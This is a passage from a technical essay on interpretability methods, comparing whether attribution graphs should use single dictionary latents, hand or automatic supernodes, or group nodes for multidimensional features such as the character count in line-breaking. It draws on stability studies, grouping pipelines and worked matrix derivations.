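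A reader also has to find the 12 terms among about 30,000 for the three heads at a single pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size, which would move the relevant ones toward the top if they are large. But the list for each head would look like four separate matches between one kind of query latent and one kind of key latent. It wouldn't show that the four are parts of one comparison, or that the three heads make the same comparison with different offsets.

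Kamath and colleagues noted that the two parallel matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example give the matrix of pair attributions a rank of at least 2. A single comparison between two circles also has rank 2, so rank alone can't distinguish them. A researcher has to look at how the weights vary across all the latents. The weights fall into separate blocks for parallel matches and follow a cosine for a comparison between circles.

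### Whether pruning can remove a split feature

Researchers rarely look at a full graph, and pruning can remove a fragmented feature even when its total influence is large. The 80% rule selects nodes one at a time, starting with the most influential, and doesn't group nodes that represent the same feature. A feature can therefore be lost if its influence is split among nodes that each rank too low to be kept.

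For example, a graph might have one feature that carries 10% of the influence, 20 other nodes that carry 4% each, and a hundred minor nodes that share the last 10%. If the feature is a single node, it ranks first and survives pruning. If it is split evenly over two latents, each carries 5% and both survive. If it is split evenly over three, each carries about 3.3% and ranks below the 20 nodes at 4%. Those 20 nodes make up the 80% of influence that pruning keeps, so pruning removes the most influential feature in the graph.

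This example is a deliberate worst case. In real graphs, a small minority of nodes carries most of the influence, so no large block of equal nodes pushes a feature out all at once. More likely, the strongest latents of a split feature survive and the weaker ones drop out, which makes the feature look less important than it is. The risk also depends on how the dictionary splits the manifold. Under clean shattering, only one or two latents are active at a given token, and their influence stays concentrated. Dilution spreads the influence over many latents at once, so the cutoff can remove a large part of it.

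Splitting a feature can also inflate its influence, because the calculation uses absolute values. If two latents of the same feature have edges of +3 and −2 into a target, they count as 5 even though their combined effect is 1. A feature whose latents partly cancel can therefore take up more of the 80% than its combined effect justifies.

An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's own influence. Splitting both features reduces both factors, so edges between split features lose influence twice. In the rotation example, each of the four edges has about a quarter of the influence that a single edge would have had. The edge threshold is a lenient 98%, which limits how many of these edges are pruned.

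Some graphs go through a cutoff before pruning. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph outward from the output, repeatedly choosing the most influential nodes found so far and computing the edges into them. They treat unexplored nodes as error nodes. The limit of 7,500 latents that Hanna and Ameisen set to save memory has a similar effect. A latent that ranks too low at this stage never gets any incoming edges, so the graph lacks the path behind it, and grouping nodes by hand afterward can't restore that path.

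The existing check on influence scores wouldn't reveal this problem. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than a latent's activation or its direct edge to the output did. But switching off one of several latents that represent the same feature has a small effect because the others remain, so a low influence score would look correct. To measure how much pruning hides, a researcher would need to switch off all the latents for one manifold together and compare the result with the sum of their individual scores.

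## The case for keeping single latents as nodes

The graph in the rotation example was accurate but hard for the reader to interpret. A researcher who wants to keep single latents as nodes can accept the full complexity tax and still argue that the right place to start is an accurate graph that software can draw for any prompt.

The main reason to keep single latents as nodes is that nobody has to name the variables in advance. To fit a curve to the character count, someone must first think of that variable and label every token with it. A dictionary learns its latents without labels, and the graph then shows which ones affected a particular output. Researchers can study the geometry later, for the variables that turn out to matter. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah thought it plausible that any multidimensional feature is also a collection of one-dimensional features that together cover the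 manifold. If he is right, a graph of single latents may be long, but it need not leave anything out.

The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues is the best example of this approach, because they began with an attribution graph and used it to find the geometry.

### The line-breaking task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends, but its input is token numbers that don't include the tokens' lengths. It has to compute how many characters the current line already has, the maximum width for this document, and whether the next word fits in the remaining space. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku gave newlines a high probability in the right places by the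 third line at every width.

Their main example limits each line to 50 characters. After two complete lines, the third reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it the line would reach 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

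The line-length limit is not given in the prompt. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the word "the" did not fit at the end of the first line, so a reader could infer only that the limit is between 49 and 52 characters. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

### The graph for the aluminum prompt

The graph begins with latents for the lengths of individual tokens. These feed two groups of latents, one for position in the current line and one for line width. The width latents are active on the newline that ended the previous line, and the position latents on the last words of the prompt, "also" and "called".

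Attention heads then compare the length of the previous line with the current character count. In the QK attributions, the top key-side latent represented a previous line of 40–60 characters, and the top query-side latent represented a current count of 35–50. These heads activate a third group of latents, which respond to the number of characters remaining. The latents in this group appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the length of the next word.

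Meanwhile, other latents predict that the next word is "aluminum". The two paths meet late in the model, at a latent that is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" latent and one of the latents for characters remaining. The overrun latent raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum", and it has more influence on the output than any other latent in the graph. Gurnee and colleagues also found latents with the opposite role, which suppress the newline when the next word barely fits.

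One advantage of the graph is that it describes the whole computation in terms of latents. Researchers can fit a curve to the model's representation of the character count, but nobody has found one for the knowledge that element 13 is aluminum. Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on latents for the parts of the task that depend on meaning.

### Ten latents for one count

Two position latents were active on "called". One seemed to respond to character counts of 35 to 55 and the other to counts of 45 to 65. To find the rest of the group, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on their wrapped prose and averaged each latent's activation at every character count. Ten latents had smooth response curves that varied strongly with the count. Their ranges overlap and widen toward the end of the line.

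The ten latents preserve most of the information. When Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the activations from these latents alone, the average reconstructions closely followed the model's own curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

The latents come from a crosscoder, a different kind of dictionary from the transcoders described earlier. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders, which read from and write to several layers, in a 2024 note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Gurnee and colleagues used a "weakly causal" crosscoder with 10 million latents, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the activations at that layer and all later ones.

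This weakens the claim that the graph is a true trace of the computation. A transcoder graph is exact for its replacement model, but a crosscoder graph has no replacement model. Kamath and colleagues, who developed this type of graph, use the encoders only to find which latents are active, and the edges through the MLPs are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the count by changing the whole subspace that contains it, so their results support the claim that the model uses the count but don't test the ten latents individually.

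### What the researchers missed without latents

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking without looking at the graph, partly to test whether latents were useful. They made little progress using patching, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another, and probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from the activations.

In hindsight, they could see that this was because they had not known to treat the line width and the character count as separate quantities, and had not expected the model to represent the width only on newline tokens. They had also started with probes that look for a quantity along a single direction. This mistake is easy to make because such probes appear to succeed. After layer 1, a linear fit predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the counts lie on a curve.

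The graph's edges led back to the previous newline, which showed the researchers where to look for the width. The QK attributions showed which two quantities the heads were comparing. Several counting latents were often active at once with different strengths, which made the researchers suspect that each latent covered part of a curve. They then examined the attention heads involved and worked out the geometry.

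This is good evidence for starting with latents, but it comes from one team's account of one project. Nobody ran a parallel attempt with better probes, and the team already had a very large dictionary and years of experience with such tools.

The latents weren't enough on their own, either. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the passages that activated them didn't reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues tested them on text with known line widths. The dictionary had narrowed the search to these candidates, but a person still had to guess the variable and build a dataset to test the guess.

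The effort of training a dictionary is also shared across many projects. HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads that Anthropic described on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, uses latents from a weakly causal crosscoder of the same size. One of its examples uses a circuit of four latents to explain how a head copies text in poetry, which a curve fitted to the character count would not help explain.

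### Whether the tiling is canonical

The case for single latents is stronger if the ten counting latents are a natural way to divide the curve. Otherwise the "35 to 55" latent is an arbitrary result of one training run, and a second dictionary might have latents for 30 to 50 and 40 to 60 characters instead. Olah left open whether a manifold has a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes it especially naturally.

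Gurnee and colleagues call the tiling of the character count "in some sense canonical." They compared crosscoders of three sizes and found counting latents with very similar response curves, which widen gradually in the same way. The angles between the decoder directions were also fairly consistent. They conclude that the runaway tiling that worried Michaud and colleagues doesn't occur here, because larger dictionaries didn't cut the curve into ever finer pieces.

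Their proposed explanation is that every line starts at zero, which fixes the position of the first latent and, through it, the positions of the others. If this is correct, the result may not extend to closed curves. A continuous circle, such as a circle of hues, has no starting point, so rotating the whole set of latents around it gives an equally good tiling. The days of the week may be an exception, because they behave like seven separate states, each of which could anchor a latent.

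The same study also found three latents that all respond to counts of about 20 to 45 but differ in how they respond to line width. One is active at every width, one is more active in documents with long lines, and one is more active when a line is nearly full. A count of 30 could therefore appear in a graph as different sets of nodes in different documents. The third latent depends on both the count and the width, so a position on the counting curve isn't enough to describe it. A response curve that averages over all widths would hide such differences, so similar curves from three dictionaries don't show that the dictionaries split the latents in the same way.

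Bhalla and colleagues expect tilings to vary. They argue that manifolds would naturally cause SAEs trained on the same activations to learn different latents, which researchers already knew could happen. If several tilings represent a curve equally well, different training runs can produce different ones. They found that latents matched poorly across SAEs while the joint coordinates agreed, which fits this explanation. This doesn't directly contradict the result for Haiku, because they studied other manifolds in other models.

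### Training the same dictionary again

A more direct test is to train the same dictionary several times, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of that SAE's decoder vectors. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

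Together, the unstable latents spanned a similar subspace in each run, even though their individual directions changed. In a synthetic test with known multidimensional features, SAEs also recovered the right subspaces but divided them differently from seed to seed. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity.

However, the unstable latents in GPT-2 do not look much like a tiled curve. They span a subspace whose effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, whereas the character count needs only six dimensions. They were also active less than half as often as stable latents, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing a set of them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. One can therefore reasonably defend using single latents as nodes by arguing that the important ones tend to recur.

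But a cosine threshold of 0.7 is a poor test for small manifolds, because it allows two directions to differ by more than 45 degrees. Suppose ten latents tile a circle at intervals of 36 degrees, and a second training run produces the same tiling rotated by 18 degrees. Every latent responds to a different range, but each has a counterpart 18 degrees away, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Even with only four latents, the nearest counterpart is at most 45 degrees away, and its similarity of 0.707 still passes. Every latent would therefore pass the test even if the tiling could rotate freely, so high recurrence rates don't show that tilings of circles are canonical.

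Comparing when the latents are active avoids this problem. Lim, Dasari and colleagues did this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small open model. They found that latents with many close neighbors recurred more often, although they had expected these latents to be less stable because a crowded region seemed to leave room for rotation. Crowding alone predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.816, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

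Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations, and 0.95 among the most crowded tenth of latents. If a tiling had shifted along a curve between runs, the matched latents would have covered different ranges and the correlation should have been lower. This is evidence against shifting tilings as a general explanation of unstable dictionaries.

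The stability result may not apply to latents like the ones for the character count. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues studied, a latent and its nearest neighbor had almost uncorrelated activations, while neighboring counting latents overlap. Lim and colleagues did not look for particular manifolds, and all their runs used the training data in the same order, which probably made the latents easier to match. Stability also depended heavily on sparsity. Across three seeds, 64% of the dictionary was stable with 64 latents active at a time, but only 3% was stable with 256 active, partly because most of the latents had died.

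### Latents that match neurons

These studies used SAEs, whereas most attribution graphs use transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents are close copies of individual neurons in the MLP that the transcoder replaces. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder nearly align with the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron. In the public transcoders they examined, these latents accounted for 38% to 83% of all latent activations two-thirds of the way through the model.

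To test stability, they trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, changing only the seed. A latent recurred if both its encoder and its decoder had a close match in the other transcoder. Their counts give these rates:

| Latents in the transcoder | Share of neuron-matching latents that recur | Share of other latents that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
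| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

A latent that copies a neuron has a fixed target in the model, so it can recur across training runs. The other latents have no such target, and many hardly moved from their random starting directions during training. Widening the transcoder from 256,000 latents to a million added very few that recur, raising their number from 20,400 to about 22,000.

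Most stable latents are neurons in most of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, but not in the type closest to Anthropic's, which they trained with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, as Ameisen and colleagues did. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 latents in the whole dictionary matched neurons. At least 54,000 therefore recurred without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain why. Even so, about three-quarters of the latents did not recur.

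A second result is relevant to whether the graph is a true trace. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of each MLP and its transcoder change when the input changes slightly. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. The neuron-matching latents alone reached the same score, while the remaining latents reached only 0.05. Latents that match no neuron may therefore help to reproduce an MLP's output on a given prompt without reflecting how the MLP would respond to a different input. They tested only very small changes, not larger interventions.

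They also repeated part of the line-breaking study, using *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80 characters. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, they picked the eight latents with the cleanest peaks at particular character counts. Seven of the eight had a response curve similar to that of a single neuron, and most of these also matched the neuron's weights.

This suggests another reason a tiling might be canonical. If the model's neurons each respond to one stretch of the line, dictionaries of any size could end up with the same stretches by copying the neurons. But the eight latents were the clearest cases in one layer. A looser filter across all layers found 142 latents with a peak, and only 27 of them matched neurons. Copying also doesn't guarantee one latent per neuron. In one case, two latents matched the same neuron and had slightly shifted response curves.

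The explanation is also hard to transfer to Haiku. Its counting latents are in layers one and two and come from a crosscoder trained on the residual stream, where attention heads build up the count. Neuron-matching latents are much less common early in a model. In graphs for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 13% to 25% of the nodes in the first third of the layers and 56% to 60% in the last third. Settling the matter for Haiku would require retraining the crosscoder with several seeds and comparing the counting latents' response curves at each line width. Gurnee and colleagues report only the comparison between sizes.

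If the most reliable latents are copies of neurons, researchers could skip the dictionary and use the neurons themselves as nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a version that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and adds a small trained correction. It matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Neurons did much worse than transcoder latents on very specific concepts. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", the passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the pair 76% of the time, compared with 0% for the best neuron.

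## The case for grouping latents into one node

To read a graph of single latents, researchers usually sort the latents by hand into supernodes, and the simplified diagrams they publish usually show only the supernodes. If people need groups to understand a graph, the groups could serve as its nodes from the start. But the groups that researchers now make are seldom the ones needed to reconstruct a curved feature.

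### How researchers form supernodes

In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three latents are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters for this prompt. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode.

The criteria for grouping latents depend on the claim the graph is meant to illustrate. Latents may be grouped into a supernode if they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. In general, the members of a supernode should promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They don't need to have a single meaning. In one graph, a supernode for Michael Jordan includes a latent that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

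Dictionaries represent some concepts only with groups of latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents were more specific in larger dictionaries. A "say during" supernode therefore has different members on different prompts, which makes it hard to study how a mechanism generalizes.

An edge between two supernodes is a single number. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues sum the edges from the source's members into each member of the target, then take a weighted average over the target's members. They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder vectors or the graph's table of edges, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

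### Automating the grouping

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, and several teams have tried to automate the work. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test how each latent responds to variations of the prompt. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model lists the main concepts and writes a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software then records where each latent is most active.

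One latent in Gemma-2-2B peaks on "is" in the original prompt and also on "the" and "as" in the related prompts. The word "capital" comes next at each of these positions, so the software labels the latent "say capital". Fixed thresholds sort the latents into four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of words, promoting a word, and representing a relation or context. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

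On the Dallas prompt, this method put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, while human annotators had put 21 latents into five. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the latents for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. They then swapped entities in both directions in four domains and ran two controls, one using random latents matched in number and layer, and the other using the most influential latents matched in total influence.

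| Domain | Successful swaps, automatic supernodes | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These success rates are generous, because a swap counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes works at any of several strengths, while the random control had only three draws per pair. Even so, the gaps are mostly too large for the extra attempts to explain. Suppressing the original answer is a poor test on its own. In three of the four domains, random latents suppressed it more than the supernodes did, but they rarely produced the new answer.

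Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, group latents by the contexts in which they are most active. They represent each context by the model's internal vectors from all layers, joined end to end, and weight it by the latent's activation there. This makes latents from different layers comparable, which their decoder vectors are not. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is the smallest cost of moving one weighted set of contexts onto the other:

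$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ is a context of the first latent, $z_q$ is a context of the second, $c$ is the cost of moving weight between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from $z_p$ to $z_q$. The resulting distance is the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport. A standard clustering algorithm then groups latents that are close under this distance into supernodes.

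Cao and colleagues tested the groups on 200 circuits built from SAE latents. A language model wrote a caption from half of a supernode's members, then had to pick out the other half from a mixed set. It was right 60% of the time for 50-node circuits in Gemma-2-2B reduced to five supernodes, compared with 58% for groups made by a language model and 55% for the better of two methods based on decoder vectors. In GPT-2, the best decoder method did equally well, at 69%. The gain is small given how much more elaborate the distance measure is.

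The simplest approach is to ask a language model to group the latents. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each latent using five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The model then grouped the 50 most influential latents, assigned the rest in batches, and made a final pass to merge, drop or correct groups. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 latents.

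Patel and colleagues compared automatic groups with human ones in two tests, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In the first, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to find its one member among ten latents, using their descriptions. It succeeded 93% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. This test favors the automatic groups, since the pipeline formed them from the same kind of description. In the second test, the model had to pick out passages that activate the supernode's members, and it scored 83% for the automatic groups and 82% for the human ones. The automatic groups are probably about as coherent as the human ones, but not more so.

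Supernodes also work well on simple factual questions. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the pipeline produced a supernode for the unstated state or country. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it.

On about 200 addition prompts, however, the pipeline produced 1,885 supernodes, of which only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after text in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign. These supernodes still scored 87% and 70% on the two tests, where chance is 10% and 50%. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, a much weaker property than revealing how the model computes.

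### Sharing a role and sharing a manifold

The three "Digital" latents belong together because they play the same role on one prompt, whereas the ten counting latents in Haiku do because they each cover part of one curve. A group node is a single node that stands for all the latents representing one feature manifold. It would have the same members on every prompt, and for the counting latents its value would change with the count.

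The automatic methods are unlikely to produce such a node. Probe prompting names each latent after a word, so latents for Monday and Thursday would go into different supernodes, and a latent for "35 to 55 characters" has no word to be named after. Under the optimal-transport distance, neighboring latents on a curve may be close, but latents at opposite ends are probably far apart, so clustering could cut the curve into several arcs. A language model could group the counting latents if their descriptions mentioned position in the line, but in the line-breaking study, reading the passages that activated such latents didn't reveal what they did.

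The usual criteria for supernodes also rule out many correct groups. Take one of the ten-latent circles from the rotation example, and suppose the score of some output token depends on the direction at 0 degrees. The weight from a latent at angle $a$ to that token is $\cos a$, so the latents at 0, 36, 72, 288 and 324 degrees raise the token's score and the other five lower it.

For a point at 90 degrees, the latents at 72 and 108 degrees are both active at 0.526, and their edges to the token are +0.16 and −0.16. Requiring the members of a supernode to have effects of the same sign would separate these two latents, although both are needed to specify the position. The members don't promote each other either, since the latents at 0 and 180 degrees are never active together.

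These signs are derived from an idealized circle, and those in a real model could differ. All points of the weekday cone share a component that tracks intensity, so a later node that responds mainly to this component would receive positive input from every weekday latent. The conflict arises for nodes that depend on which day it is, and these nodes are the reason to trace the circle.

Interventions also have different effects on the two kinds of group. To test a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues usually replace each member's activation with its negative. This suppresses the concept for the "Digital" latents, but for latents on a circle centered at the origin, it writes the opposite point, which is another value of the same feature. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the negative of Monday lies halfway between Thursday and Friday.

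### Using exclusion to find a manifold

If latents on the same manifold exclude each other, their exclusion can help to find them. Bhalla and colleagues built a method on this idea. They first reduce each activation to a sign, with $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not. They then fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \text{constant}$$

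Here $p(\mathbf{s})$ is the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive latents. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how latents $i$ and $j$ are related when the states of all the other latents are held fixed. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if one tends to exclude the other, and zero exactly when they are independent under that condition.

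Ordinary correlation doesn't have this property. Latents for "oven" and "teaspoon" might be correlated only because both tend to occur with a latent for recipes. In the Ising model, their couplings to the recipe latent could account for that correlation, leaving the coupling between them near zero.

Bhalla and colleagues choose the couplings that best predict each latent's state from the states of the others, with a penalty against overfitting, because fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of active latents. They then run Louvain community detection, an algorithm that finds densely connected parts of a network, on the absolute values of the couplings. Because the values are absolute, latents that strongly exclude each other can end up in the same community, just like latents that fire together. Finally, they test whether a few dimensions account for most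 of the variation in each community's activations.

The signs of the couplings within a group also indicate how the dictionary has divided the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues average these signs over all pairs of latents. The average is near 1 when the group captures the manifold, near −1 when the manifold is shattered, and near zero when dilution produces a mixture of signs. The boundaries between these categories are unclear in practice. For example, ten latents on a circle form 45 pairs, of which ten are overlapping neighbors and 35 never fire together. If the couplings are positive for the neighbors and negative for the other pairs, the average is −0.56, which counts as shattering or dilution depending on the researcher's threshold.

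On their synthetic benchmark, decoding the activations through the groups the method found reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five measures of similarity on real SAE latents:

- the cosine similarity of the decoders;
- the probability that one latent is active given that the other is;
- the correlation between activation strengths;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance;
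- the Ising couplings.

One experiment took the three best latents for each of three manifolds (colors, days and temperatures) and tested whether each measure separated the nine latents into the right groups. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated them most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed.

The result covers only nine latents, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth using, since a simple conditional probability did about as well. Decoder similarity can also be useful, as Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 by clustering on it. But it can miss latents that belong together. Two latents on opposite sides of a circle have decoders that point in opposite directions, and two latents that span a plane can have perpendicular decoders, just as two unrelated latents can.

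Bhalla and colleagues applied the method without labels to one of their Llama SAEs, which has 32,768 latents. It recovered known manifolds for temperature, color and political bias, and found one that nobody had been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, from measurement error to imprecision. Finding such unexpected manifolds is an advantage over fitting curves to labeled data. However, the paper's steering experiments cover only temperatures, ages, years, colors and days, so evidence that the model uses the uncertainty manifold is still missing.

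Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one thing (mixed selectivity), which muddles the pattern of which latents fire together. Dilution makes this worse, because its mixture of positive and negative couplings doesn't form clear communities. They say most trained SAEs are in the dilution regime, so the method is least reliable on the SAEs where grouping is most needed.

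Exclusion is also hard to detect between rare latents. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in a thousand would both be active on only about one token in a million, so finding no overlap in a million tokens is weak evidence that they exclude each other. A researcher needs far more text, or text chosen because the feature is common in it.

Scale is another obstacle. The SAE in the search has about 540 million pairs of latents, and Haiku's largest cross-layer transcoder has about 450 trillion. Researchers would first have to narrow a dictionary of that size to a small set of candidates. An attribution graph could supply some candidates, but it contains only the latents active on its prompt, and latents that exclude each other appear in different graphs.

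### Vector activations and matrix edges

Besides the right latents, a group node needs a vector as its activation, and the edge between two group nodes needs to be a matrix. The single numbers that supernodes use aren't enough. In the earlier rotation example, the edge between the two supernodes has the same value whether the source is at 18 or 198 degrees, although the results are on opposite sides of the target circle. The vector and matrix both follow from the edge formula for single latents, but the derivation below goes beyond what Ameisen and colleagues do with supernodes.

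Suppose a source group $S$ has $m$ latents in one layer of a per-layer transcoder. Put their activations into a list $\mathbf{a}_S$ and their decoder vectors into the columns of a matrix $D_S$. The group as a whole writes the vector $D_S\mathbf{a}_S$. Now put the encoders of the target group $T$ into the columns of $E_T$, and let $J$ be the matrix from the edge formula that carries vectors from one layer to the other. The source group's contribution to the target latents' preactivations is

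$$\mathbf{h}_{S\to T} = W\mathbf{a}_S, \qquad W = E_T^{T} J^{T} D_S$$

Each entry of $W$ is the ordinary weight between one source latent and one target latent. For the two circles, $W$ is the ten-by-ten table of cosines. With a cross-layer transcoder, $W$ is a sum of such products over the layers the source writes to.

To shrink the table, choose a few perpendicular unit vectors that span the source's decoders and make them the columns of $Q_S$. Then $D_S = Q_S C_S$, where $C_S$ holds the coordinates of each decoder. Do the same for the target's encoders, with unit vectors $P_T$. The node's activation and the edge become

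$$\mathbf{u}_S = C_S\,\mathbf{a}_S, \qquad M = P_T^{T} J^{T} Q_S$$

and the target receives $M\mathbf{u}_S$. In the rotation example, the source latents at 0 and 36 degrees are both active at 0.526, so

$$\mathbf{u}_S = 0.526\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 0.526\begin{pmatrix}0.81\\0.59\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.95\\0.31\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the point at 18 degrees. The edge is the matrix for a rotation by 72 degrees, and multiplying gives the point at 90 degrees:

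$$M\mathbf{u}_S = \begin{pmatrix}0.31 & -0.95\\ 0.95 & 0.31\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.95\\0.31\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Moving the source to 198 degrees changes $\mathbf{u}_S$ but not the edge. Two nodes and one edge now describe every position on the circle, whereas single latents needed 20 nodes and 100 weights.

Each singular value of $M$ is the factor by which $M$ stretches or shrinks one direction in the source, and the number of values well above zero is the number of the feature's dimensions that pass along the edge. For the rotation, both singular values are 1. If the target responded only to the first coordinate of the circle, one would be 1 and the other 0. The large table $W$ gives the same count, but the sizes of its singular values are less useful because they depend on the number of latents. With ten latents on each circle, its two nonzero singular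 values are both 5, and with 20 they are both 10, even though the computation hasn't changed.

Real decoders never lie exactly in a plane, so the count depends on which weak directions a researcher chooses to discard. The matrix $M$ also shares the graph's limits. If the information travels through an attention head, $M$ includes the attention weight from this one prompt. The target's latents still apply their thresholds to their inputs, so multiplying the matrices along a path doesn't give the effect of the whole path.

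QK attribution shrinks in the same way. For one head, the contribution of a query group and a key group to the attention score is

$$\mathbf{u}_q^{T}\left(Q_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, Q_k\right)\mathbf{u}_k$$

For two circles, the matrix in the middle has four entries, so describing three heads that compare the same pair of circles takes 12 numbers instead of 300 pair weights. A reader can also check whether the three matrices are rotations by different angles.

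Group nodes could also fix some of the problems with pruning. The length of $M\mathbf{u}_S$ is a natural measure of an edge's strength, and contributions of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. Pruning would then evaluate a split feature as a single node. But this works only if the software forms the groups before it prunes, and researchers normally form supernodes afterward.

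$\mathbf{u}_S$ may not fully preserve a manifold's shape. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the days and colors in several ways, using three latents for each manifold. Projecting the model's own activations onto the space spanned by the three decoders reproduced the shape best. Rebuilding the points from the latents' activations, as a group node does, was less faithful. Three latents are probably too few for either manifold, so missing latents may explain part of the distortion. A group node that omits members would have the same problem, and the missing part of the curve would remain in the graph as separate latents.

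### Latents that belong to two groups

Cao and colleagues require supernodes not to overlap, and community detection also assigns each latent to one group. Some latents don't fit into a single group. For example, one of Haiku's counting latents depends on both the character count and the line width.

A latent that fits more than one group causes little trouble for supernodes, since it can join one supernode on one prompt and a different one on the next. But a group node has to keep the same members on every prompt. If the latent belongs to both the count group and the width group, the graph counts its contribution twice, and the edges into a later node no longer add up to that node's value.

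One remedy is to divide the latent's output between the two nodes. Suppose the count and width features occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the latent's decoder has a component of length 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. At an activation of 2, the latent contributes 1.6 to the count node and 1.2 to the width node, and no part of its output is counted twice. If the subspaces overlap, as superposition makes likely, there is no unique way to divide the decoder.

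Dividing the decoder also does not change the encoder. The latent applies one threshold to a combination of count and width, so neither node alone determines whether it is active. Merging the groups into a single node for all pairs of count and width would solve this. But the merged node has more dimensions and may share latents with other groups. If mixed selectivity is as common as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, repeated merging could put a large part of the dictionary into one node.

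It is probably safer to leave such a latent as an ordinary node with edges to and from both groups. The sums stay exact, and the graph shows where the two features interact. Some nodes then have vectors and others have single numbers.

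## The case for training replacement models with multidimensional units

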